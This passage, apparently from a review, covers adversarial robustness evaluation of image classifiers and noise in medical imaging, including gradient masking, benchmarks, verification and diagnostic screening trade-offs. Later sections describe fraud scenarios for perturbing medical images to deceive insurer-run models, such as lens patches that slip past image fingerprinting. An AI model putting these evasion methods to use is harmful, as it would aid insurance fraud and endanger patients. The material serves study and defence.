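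- Shattered gradients are missing altogether. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the slope is zero. A slightly larger change can still push the pixel to the next level.
- Stochastic gradients contain random noise. If a defence resizes the picture at random each time, the direction that fools the network on one run may not work on the next.

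Some results are signs of gradient masking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points to cases where one-step FGSM finds errors that a multi-step attack misses. Another sign is an attack that uses no gradient doing better than one that does. Ford and colleagues proposed measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise as a further check.

Masking can occur without an obvious obstacle such as rounding. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking in a model made entirely of ordinary differentiable layers. The cause was a small convolutional network placed in front of the classifier.

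### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Weak attack settings can also make a defence look stronger than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a group of networks trained to differ from one another. Its designers had tested it with many attacks, but they ran the main multi-step ones for only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge of the budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction, so the attack can't correct an early mistake and still use the full budget.

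AutoAttack removes most of these choices by fixing the settings in advance. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it combines four attacks:

| Attack | How it searches |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted | PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts during the search |
| Auto-PGD, targeted | The same search aimed at chosen wrong labels, using a loss that stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by ten |
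| Fast Adaptive Boundary, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong label |
| Square Attack | Tries random square patches of colour and keeps those that help, using only the scores |

The second attack helps against vanishing gradients, because inflating the scores no longer flattens the loss. Square Attack needs no gradient at all.

RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used benchmark of its kind, ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its rules limit entries to networks that generally have nonzero gradients, produce their output without randomness and don't run an optimisation for each picture. AutoAttack is more likely to overestimate the robustness of networks that break these rules. The leaderboard has no undefended networks, so it doesn't show how much a defence lowers accuracy on clean images.

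A figure reported "under AutoAttack" can also come from a reduced version of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out the boundary attack, used 40 steps instead of 100 and tested a quarter of the images. The paper gives sensible reasons, including that computing power was limited and that the omitted attack is weak against these models. But using fewer attacks and steps can only reduce the number of errors found, so the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard.

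### A defence that collapsed

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and takes class scores from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then rescales the scores and, for each class, uses the third-highest value across the layers, so that one layer with badly wrong scores can't determine the answer.

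The defence looked robust. It did well against AutoAttack even though it used no adversarial training. When its designers altered a blank image to make the network more likely to label it "cat", cat-like shapes appeared, as they often do with networks that really are robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then trained the defence with its published code and attacked it with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. They used only known techniques:

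| Attack, on 100 test images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over many random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

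CrossMax made the gradient unreliable for the attack, so the attackers computed perturbations on a copy of the defence without it and applied them to the real one. After plain PGD, this step lowered accuracy the most on both datasets, by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on CIFAR-100. The attackers also averaged gradients over random runs, which reduced the effect of the added noise. An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

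A simple check would have given earlier warning that the attack was unreliable. Testers replace the network's last layer with one built so that an error exists close to every image, then run the attack from the defence's own evaluation. A sound attack should find all of these errors, but this one found only 60%.

The first version of the re-test also had a bug, which Fort found. Each stage of the attack measured the allowed change from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could grow to ten times the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected their results, and now save the altered pictures to disk and check them with a separate program. Such problems are common enough that Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for the attacks themselves, described in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. They found that many robustness tests rely on mismatched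 models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation.

### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness, the share of random perturbations that leave the model's answer correct, has a simple formula. For an image x with true label y, it is

PR(x, γ) = P[f(x + δ) = y]

where f is the classifier, γ is the budget and δ is a random perturbation from a distribution that the tester chooses. Testers usually report the average over many images, or the share of images that reach a threshold such as 0.99.

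A network can score almost perfectly under random noise and still fail completely under worst-case noise. In PRBench, a vision transformer trained on uniform noise kept 99.5% of its correct answers under random changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, but had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Even a classifier that scored 99.9% would have little protection against an attacker. By the half-space formula, its nearest error would be at an L2 distance of about 0.056, while an attacker with the same budget can move a CIFAR-10 image as far as 1.74.

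Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness more than training on random noise does. That depends on how they count. Their score covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so it ignores the clean accuracy that adversarial training gives up. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that the network gets right in noise:

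| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | PR at 8/255 | PR at 0.12 | Right overall at 8/255 | Right overall at 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Training on uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

At 8/255, the adversarially trained network has the best PR score but gets the fewest images right. Its advantage is real in heavy noise, where it is well ahead in both PR score and accuracy.

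PRBench also uses only 100 random perturbations per image, which is enough to estimate an average over thousands of images but not to support a strong claim about any one of them. A classifier that gets an image wrong under 3% of perturbations would still classify it correctly in all 100 trials about one time in twenty.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

A real camera or scanner may produce neither uniform nor Gaussian noise, though both are convenient to test with. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore define NPPR as the probabilistic robustness under the most damaging distribution in a permitted set. They prove that it lies between the worst-case measure and the ordinary probabilistic one. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, NPPR equals the worst-case measure, because the most damaging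 distribution can then be one that always produces the attacker's perturbation.

To estimate NPPR, researchers train a small network to produce a mixture of Gaussian distributions, then enlarge the resulting low-resolution noise to the size of the picture. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a noise budget of 8/255, ordinary probabilistic robustness was 99.3%. NPPR ranged from 86.5% to 95.0% across different choices of what the noise could depend on, and accuracy under ten steps of PGD was 6.3%. All these figures include only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added.

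Wang and colleagues present NPPR as a conservative estimate of a model's robustness, but their own results show that it can be too high. Noise that can depend on the picture should do at least as much damage as fixed noise, because fixed noise is a special case of it. Yet the search found picture-dependent noise that left NPPR at 95.0%, and fixed noise that lowered it to 91.1%, so the search for picture-dependent noise must have missed more damaging examples. The method therefore gives an upper bound on the true figure, as an attack does.

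### Which measure suits safety

Supporters of probabilistic measures argue that many applications need the risk of an error to be acceptably low, not zero. Nobody chooses a scanner's noise to make a classifier report a tumour in a healthy scan. Zhang and colleagues, who favour the probabilistic measure for hospitals, add that worst-case settings may not represent real use. The argument for worst-case testing is strongest where somebody gains from an error, but it also applies to accidental errors to some extent. If no noise up to a given size can make a network err, the network is safe from noise in that range, whatever its distribution.

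A small average error rate also adds up. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean 108 misread frames. Whether they matter depends on if they are scattered or consecutive, which a per-image error rate doesn't show.

The main papers supporting the probabilistic view, including PRBench and the work on NPPR, come from one group at the University of Warwick. Even PRBench acknowledges that safety-critical uses may put more weight on the worst case. The more convincing position is that the two measures serve different purposes. A probability is more informative for accidental noise, provided that the tester has measured the actual device's noise, but it is the wrong measure for deliberate manipulation because an attacker doesn't choose at random. Neither measure covers heavy fog or strong blur if the test limits changes to a few brightness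 steps.

### Formal verification

Formal verification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a given image, it tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. A simple method tracks the range of values each unit can take under those perturbations.

Suppose two inputs are a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and each can change by up to 0.05 in either direction. One unit computes a − b, which can range from 0.20 to 0.40. Another computes a + b − 0.5, which can range from 0.10 to 0.30. If the correct class's lead is twice the first output minus the second, it is at least 2 × 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.10. The proof succeeds because the lead stays positive, so the answer can't change.

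With a budget of 0.07, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.02, so the proof fails. But the true minimum is 0.12, so the answer is still safe. The limit is too low because the calculation combined the lowest value of the first unit with the highest value of the second, and no single choice of a and b produces both. Such errors grow from layer to layer, which is why quick methods often fail to prove anything about large networks.

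Exact methods avoid this but can take far too long, because each ReLU unit is either on or off and the number of combinations doubles with every unit. Reluplex, an early exact verifier, handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units. Later tools have verified much larger networks, most easily those trained to be easy to verify, but an exact proof for a full-size image network is still usually infeasible.

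Verification and attacks together give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. If a verifier proves 300 of 1,000 test images safe and 450 survive every attack, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 45%. The proof covers only changes within the stated budget. For a new patient's scan, it can show that such changes won't alter the diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis is right.

### What a robustness figure must state

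A reader can interpret a robustness figure only if it comes with these details:

- The norm and budget. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same network kept 34.9% of its correct answers under PGD at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, 6.3% at 8/255 and 0.05% at 16/255.
- The attack, including the number of steps and restarts, and whether the testers adapted it to the defence.
- The attacker's access: the weights, the scores, only the labels, or a substitute model.
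- For corruptions, the type and severity, how the testers stored the images, and whether the network trained on similar damage.
- For random noise, the distribution and the number of samples per image.
- The test set and its size, and whether the figure leaves out images that the network already got wrong. With 100 images and a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone can shift the result by about 10 percentage points either way.
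- The clean accuracy of the same network, ideally next to that of an undefended one.

A usable summary of the failed defence's results would give its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 test images as 88.9% without an attack and 11.3% under a white-box PGD attack adapted to the defence, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

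## Ordinary image noise in diagnostic models

Most of the noise in hospital images is accidental, and its form depends on the machine. An X-ray made with too few photons looks grainy, while a patient who moves in an MRI scanner leaves faint copies of the moving part across the image. A classifier that handles one kind of noise may fail on the other, so a robustness test is only useful if its noise resembles the noise in real hospital images.

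### Where the noise comes from

An X-ray detector counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the count has a standard deviation of √N (this is Poisson noise), so the noise relative to the signal is 1/√N. A pixel with 10,000 photons has 1% noise. Cutting the radiation dose to a quarter leaves 2,500 photons and 2% noise.

A CT scanner counts the X-ray photons that pass through the body from many angles and takes the logarithm of each count to work out how much radiation the body absorbed. For a count of N photons, the error in that logarithm is about 1/√N. Few photons get through thick bone. If a ray through both hips delivers only 100 photons, its error is ten times that of a ray delivering 10,000, and the reconstruction spreads the error along the ray's path as a streak. CT noise is therefore uneven and correlated between pixels, unlike the Gaussian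 noise in most tests.

MRI noise has a different distribution. In a simple scan, the machine measures two components of a radio signal, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and displays their combined length:

M = √((A + n₁)² + n₂²)

Here A is the true signal and n₁ and n₂ are the noise. M follows a Rician distribution, which is nearly Gaussian where the signal is strong. Where A is zero, the average of M is about 1.25σ, so noise makes dark areas look grey. The scanner also collects its data as spatial frequencies, often over several minutes. Each measurement affects the whole picture, so a brief movement can produce ghost copies far from the part that moved.

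In ultrasound, echoes from many tiny structures add up or cancel out, which produces a grainy pattern called speckle. In uniform tissue, the standard deviation of the echo strength is about 52% of its average, so brighter tissue has stronger speckle. Averaging repeated images from the same position doesn't remove speckle, because the same structures produce the same pattern.

Pathology slides vary mostly in colour and focus. Laboratories stain tissue differently, scanners reproduce the colours differently, and an uneven section can be partly out of focus. Retinal photographs suffer from glare, dirty lenses, small pupils and cataracts, which blur the view into the eye. Storing images as JPEGs can damage them further, because the compression discards fine detail within blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. At strong settings, the edges of the blocks become visible.

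### Imitating the noise

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, built a medical counterpart to ImageNet-C. It covers 12 datasets and nine kinds of imaging, with pictures of 224 by 224 pixels and five levels of severity. Every dataset gets JPEG compression and pixelation, plus corruptions chosen for its type of image:

| Images | Additional corruptions |
|---|---|
| Pathology slides and blood cells | Defocus, motion blur, brightness, contrast, saturation, stain deposits, air bubbles |
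| Chest X-rays and abdominal CT | Four kinds of pixel noise, Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction |
| Skin photographs | Four kinds of pixel noise, three kinds of blur, brightness, contrast, black corners, overlaid characters |
| Retinal photographs | Gaussian and speckle noise, defocus, motion blur, reduced brightness and contrast |
| Retinal OCT scans | Speckle, defocus, motion blur, reduced contrast |
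| Breast ultrasound | Speckle, motion blur, brightness, reduced contrast |

The twelfth dataset contains microscope images of tissue, to which the benchmark adds impulse noise, Gaussian blur and changes in brightness and contrast. None of the datasets contains MRI scans, so the benchmark can't test how models handle ghosting or Rician noise.

Di Salvo and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset and averaged the results:

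| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 78.9% | 72.0% |

VGG16 was the best network on clean images, but the transformer was well ahead on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 did worse than AlexNet, although it is far better on ImageNet-C, so a hospital can't choose a robust network by its score on ordinary photographs. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect that training set size matters, and the smallest of these datasets has only 546 training images.

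The corruptions only roughly imitate real noise. They are applied to the finished image, so the noise added to a CT slice has none of the streaks that reconstruction produces. Shrinking the images also removes real noise. When a chest X-ray 2,000 pixels across is reduced to 224, each new pixel covers about 80 original ones, and averaging 80 independent values cuts their noise to about a ninth.

### Small images and small models

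Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness on PathMNIST, a dataset of bowel tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-18 was 90.68% accurate on the clean images.

| Corruption | Probabilistic robustness, ResNet-18 | Probabilistic robustness, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Increased brightness | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Reduced brightness | 76.83% | 77.03% |
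| Saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

The larger network was more accurate on clean images but hardly better under motion blur. Zhang and colleagues follow the PRBench protocol, so their scores may leave out images that the network misclassified without corruption. If so, ResNet-18 classified only about 36% of all test images correctly under motion blur (0.402 × 0.907).

The paper gives neither the image size nor the strength of the blur, so it's hard to say how often a real microscope would produce pictures this bad. Mouton and colleagues also found large losses on corrupted PathMNIST images, though theirs were only 32 pixels wide.

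Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested ZACH-ViT, a small vision transformer meant for hospitals with little data. It ignores where in the picture each patch came from. They trained it and three other small models on seven MedMNIST datasets, with 50 images per class, then applied noise, blur, changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and blanked-out areas.

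ZACH-ViT ranked first overall, with an average rank of 1.57 on both clean and corrupted images, and kept 92% of its clean score under corruption. But on skin photographs and OCT scans, it scored too low to be usable even on clean images. Its macro-F1, which combines missed and false detections over the classes and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.301 to 0.272 on skin photographs and from 0.304 to 0.255 on OCT scans. ABMIL, one of the other models, kept 96% of its clean score but started lower on most datasets. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero acknowledge that a model can retain most of its score and still perform poorly, and say that their benchmark can't replace tests in the clinic.

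### Larger models

Many newer medical systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images and then adapted to particular tasks. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such models with 40 corruptions, including metal streaks in CT, ghosting in MRI and bubbles in endoscopy.

Two of the models outline structures such as tumours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their outlines and the correct ones fell by an average of only 0.019 on brain MRI and 0.050 on endoscopy images. Nine of the 15 most damaging corruptions were specific to medical images, so a benchmark such as ImageNet-C would not include them.

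The other five models take both images and text. Cui and colleagues adapted one of them, Google's medical model MedGemma, to draw a box around the structure named in a question. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapted model could draw the box for 65.4% of clean images but only 22.3% of corrupted ones. Without this adaptation, MedGemma's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by only 3.1 points when the images were corrupted. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on corrupted ones.

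Gemini's 36.1-point loss may describe only the heaviest corruption. Cui and colleagues also report that the most damaging corruptions for this task, motion blur and Gaussian blur, reduce performance by about 8 points each, apparently averaged over the five models. Gemini's loss alone would account for about 7 of those points.

Accuracy fell much less on average in another benchmark. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on nearly 25,000 questions. Average accuracy on corrupted images was 36.6%, 3.0 percentage points lower than on clean ones.

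One likely reason for the difference is how the two groups set the severity of the corruption. Cui and colleagues used a similarity score between the original and corrupted images, which fell to between 0.5 and 0.59 at the highest level. This score doesn't measure whether a small tumour is still visible. Liu and colleagues had three radiologists set the limits so that diagnosis was difficult but still possible at the highest level, and the radiologists discarded images in which the corruption had destroyed the diagnostic evidence. Accuracy usually fell faster between mild and severe corruption than between clean images and mild corruption.

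Liu and colleagues also asked each question ten times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. This confidence score stayed high as accuracy fell, which shows that repeating a question is a poor way to detect a bad image. The score measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets the highest score.

Pathology models work closer to clinical resolution because they usually cut a full-size slide into tiles instead of shrinking it. Their main problem is variation between laboratories. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes PathoROB, a benchmark that tested 20 foundation models on data from 34 medical centres. The models remained sensitive to differences unrelated to biology. According to the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), many of these models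 represent the source hospital more strongly than the relevant biology. Bigger models aren't necessarily more robust, and one small model, H0-mini, was more robust than larger ones.

PathoROB's robustness index is higher when a model judges images as similar by their biology rather than by the source of the slide. Further training raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87 in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), so some of the sensitivity to slide source is avoidable.

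Changing scanners can also cause harm that doesn't show up in the usual summary score, the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. In one study of identical slides on different scanners, the AUC stayed largely stable while the models' probabilities shifted. For example, a hospital might refer every patient who scores above 0.5. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the hospital misses ill patients who would have scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the old scanner.

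### What lower accuracy means for screening

The effect of such errors depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) are ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears.

| Hypothetical programme | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | 10 | 990 |
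| Noise lowers sensitivity to 70% | 30 | 990 |
| Noise lowers specificity to 80% | 10 | 1,980 |
| Noise lowers both | 30 | 1,980 |

Without the noise, 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive are ill, or about one in 12. If both figures fall, 70 of the 2,050 who test positive are ill, or about one in 29. Much of this does not show up in overall accuracy. In the second row, the programme misses three times as many ill people as it does without the noise, yet its accuracy drops only from 90.0% to 89.8%.

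### Rejecting a bad image or guessing

Software can reject poor images, which avoids some errors but leaves the patient without a result. This happened in Thailand with Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 clinics. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

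Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images with the patient's records before deciding whether a visit was necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The system's accuracy held up in Thai clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk et al., 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, with about the same specificity. But the programme referred 31.5% of patients, whether for disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight.

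Rejection remained common in a much larger programme in India, where Google's system had screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 images. The system rejected 20.9% of them, while human graders found 13.1% unreadable, so it must have rejected at least 351 images that the graders could read. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients.

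On readable images, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases. It graded the rest as moderate, so the programme still referred them. The sample excluded images on which three graders couldn't agree, which probably removed some difficult cases. Brant and colleagues note that Google set the rejection threshold to favour accuracy and that each hospital could in principle adjust it.

*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) tested the RetinaLyze software at ten Danish practices. The software rejected no images, but human checkers judged 18.6% unreadable. Its sensitivity was 73.7% on all images and 80.0% without the unreadable ones.

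The difference between those two analyses gives the results for the 62 poor images alone. The software reported "no disease" for 58 of them. Four of the 62 eyes had the disease, and the software missed two. Four cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and RetinaLyze uses a support vector machine instead of a neural network. Still, it makes sense that blurred photographs would tend to be reported as healthy, because the software counts red spots and blur hides them.

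A system tested at a health centre in India had the same weakness. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders found 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, and cataracts caused or accompanied the problem in 21 of them. The software accepted 99.5% of all the eyes and recognised only about four of the 50 unreadable ones (8%).

Suppose that 2,000 of the hypothetical 10,000 people, including 20 of those who are ill, have poor images. On those images, the software's sensitivity falls to 50% and its specificity stays at 90%.

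| Policy for poor images | Missed cases | People referred |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 18 | 1,072 |
| Reject and refer | 8 | 2,864 |

Rejecting images finds ten more ill people than guessing does, but it requires 1,792 more appointments. It also assumes that everyone with a rejected image sees the specialist. If only half do, ten of the 20 ill people with rejected images stay undiagnosed, and rejecting finds no more cases than guessing did.

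Rejection is still the better default for a disease that can blind people, because a referred patient at least knows that the test gave no answer. But it works well only if the clinic can deal with the bad image straight away. The Indian programme took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupil if all of them failed. A remote specialist can also read some rejected images, as in Thailand. A clinic that can do neither may be sending its oldest patients on long, unnecessary journeys.

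Published accuracy figures often don't show how unreadable images were counted. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 3% and 24% of images were unreadable in deployed systems, and that in one study the software rejected 36% while the ophthalmologist rejected 16%. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that excluding such images can inflate accuracy. Counting them as referrals raises sensitivity but may lower specificity. A 2026 field test in Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, assessed only readable cases.

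These field studies include real noise, which the benchmarks lack, but they measure whether the software agrees with a specialist, not whether screening saved anyone's sight. Attendance at follow-up appointments is closer to that outcome, and the review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) found that more patients attended when AI did the screening. But the studies it covered had no data on unreadable images, so it is unknown whether patients with unreadable photographs also attended.

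## Deliberately altered medical images

Scanner noise occurs on its own, but a deliberate change to a scan requires someone who wants a wrong diagnosis and can get to the image before the model processes it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argue, mostly on financial grounds, that American health care provides both the motive and the opportunity. They followed the paper with an article in *Science* in 2019.

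### Who would gain

The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put the cost of medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. A common trick is "upcoding", where a hospital or doctor records the diagnosis or procedure that pays the most. Insurers spend millions on catching this and often require a particular test result before they pay. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to start requiring confirmation from a diagnostic model as well, in which case anyone who could control the model's output could also control the payment.

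In one of their examples, a dermatologist earns a fee for each operation, but the insurer pays only if a model confirms from a photograph that the patient needs surgery. The dermatologist therefore adds a perturbation to photographs of harmless moles. The motive is realistic, since a Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

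A drug company could also alter the CT scans in a trial where a model measures tumours, so that its drug seems to work. If an insurer had to cover eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could alter the photographs of mild cases so that the model classifies them as healthy.

Finlayson and colleagues call these examples hypothetical. Each depends on a rule that an insurer or regulator might adopt, and the real frauds they cite are familiar ones, such as needless surgery and inflated bills. Eight years later, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) still describe the threat as "theoretical" when they weigh it against the missed diagnoses that a defence might cause.

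### Why not just change the report?

An intruder who has broken into a hospital's records seems to have little need to add calculated noise to a scan, because they can probably change the written diagnosis instead. A dishonest doctor could more simply send the insurer a photograph of another patient's melanoma.

Finlayson and colleagues explain why someone might perturb an image rather than swap in a different one. Retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swap by comparing each picture with the patient's earlier ones, or with every picture it has already received. A small perturbation leaves those personal features intact and would pass both checks.

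They don't discuss the objection that an attacker could change the report instead of the image, but the dermatologist example shows where it fails. The insurer runs the model, so the dermatologist can alter the photograph but not the model's output. The same is true of a drug company if a regulator or an independent laboratory analyses the trial's scans. The company could even publish the altered scans, and anyone who ran the model on them would get the same false result.

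A human check makes the fraud harder, because a reviewer will notice if the model classifies an obviously harmless mole as melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues reply that a cheat would alter only borderline images, on which specialists already disagree. But a dermatologist with a borderline mole could also cheat without altering an image, by taking ten ordinary photographs and submitting the one that the model classifies as malignant. This would sometimes work, since blur and lighting alone can change a model's output, and it would leave no perturbation to find.

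### Three diagnostic models under attack

To show that the attacks were technically possible, Finlayson and colleagues trained three classifiers based on ResNet-50, one each to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. They ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02 per pixel value, which is about five brightness steps if the scale runs from 0 to 1. They then tested whether perturbations computed on a separately trained network of the same design would also fool the three classifiers.

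They also tried adversarial patches, which are computed patterns that cover part of the picture. People can see a patch, but the same one works on almost any image, so the attacker doesn't need the patient's image in advance. For comparison, they made patches from the real images that the model had assigned to the target class with the most confidence.

| Accuracy | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
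|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, using the model's weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transferred from another network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, using the weights | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

These models have only two possible answers, so every wrong answer is the one the attacker wanted. An accuracy of 0% means the model called every ill patient healthy and every healthy patient ill. Its average confidence in those answers was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on clean images. A hospital that asked a doctor to check only the low-confidence cases would have missed these errors.

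On chest X-rays, patches from real images lowered accuracy by less than three points, but they lowered the AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, barely better than chance. Accuracy probably stayed high because most of the test X-rays were healthy and the model kept classifying them as healthy. Covering part of an X-ray with almost anything may therefore make the model less reliable. The computed patch is still much worse, because it reverses the model's classifications rather than making them nearly random.

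Someone could alter a picture without access to the image file by sticking a patch on the camera lens. A camera could store a digital fingerprint of each picture when it takes it, which would reveal any later change to the file. An ophthalmologist could get round this check with a patch on the lens, because the patch would already be in the picture. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this possibility, but they pasted their patches into image files and didn't photograph any. A patch on a real lens would be out of focus, and anyone who looked at the picture would see that something was wrong.

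### What an attacker loses without the weights

An insurer is unlikely to publish its model's weights, so the transfer results are more relevant to the fraud examples than the 0% figures are. Transferred perturbations reversed nearly all the correct answers on retinal photographs, about 84% on chest X-rays and about 57% on skin photographs. Even a 57% success rate is high enough for fraud, since a failed attempt may lead only to a refused claim, but someone who wants to harm a particular patient can't rely on it.

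The attacker in these tests knew the target model's design. Finlayson and colleagues think this is realistic, because most published medical classifiers adapt one of a few standard networks and their makers often publish which one. Medical software also changes slowly, so a weakness in an installed model could last for years. Most American hospitals in 2013 still used a 1978 edition of the standard list of disease codes, although its successor dated from 1990.

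Hasan and colleagues found that transfer worked much less well between different designs. They used 27,558 images of blood cells, half containing malaria parasites, and trained a small vision transformer, Swin-Tiny. To fit it on a portable microscope, they stored its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which cut its size from 110 to 28 megabytes and left its accuracy at about 98%.

PGD run on the compressed Swin-Tiny itself reduced its accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.03. Perturbations computed on MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, left Swin-Tiny 81% accurate even with a budget of 0.1. The version with full-precision weights scored 82%, so the protection came from the difference in design between the two networks, not from the compression.

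Under the one-step attack, FGSM, the compressed model was 68% accurate and the full version only 15%, so a manufacturer that tested only with FGSM would have wrongly believed that compression made its microscope safer. Hasan and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking caused by rounding to whole numbers. That explanation doesn't fit their description of the test, in which they computed the perturbations on the full version, which doesn't use rounding.

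In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report far higher rates of transfer between models. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers with seven attacks on four collections of medical images. Limits on perturbation size ranged from 2/255 (nearly invisible) to 32/255 (easy to see). Perturbations computed on one transformer succeeded against another 91% to 93% of the time. The average success rate between convolutional networks was 72% to 82%.

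The size of the change had little effect on an attack's success. When the maximum allowed change grew sixteenfold, transfer between convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Across all 3,500 combinations, the correlation between an attack's success and the altered image's similarity to the original was −0.11. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate alone is a poor measure of an attack, because an obvious change and an invisible one can succeed equally often.

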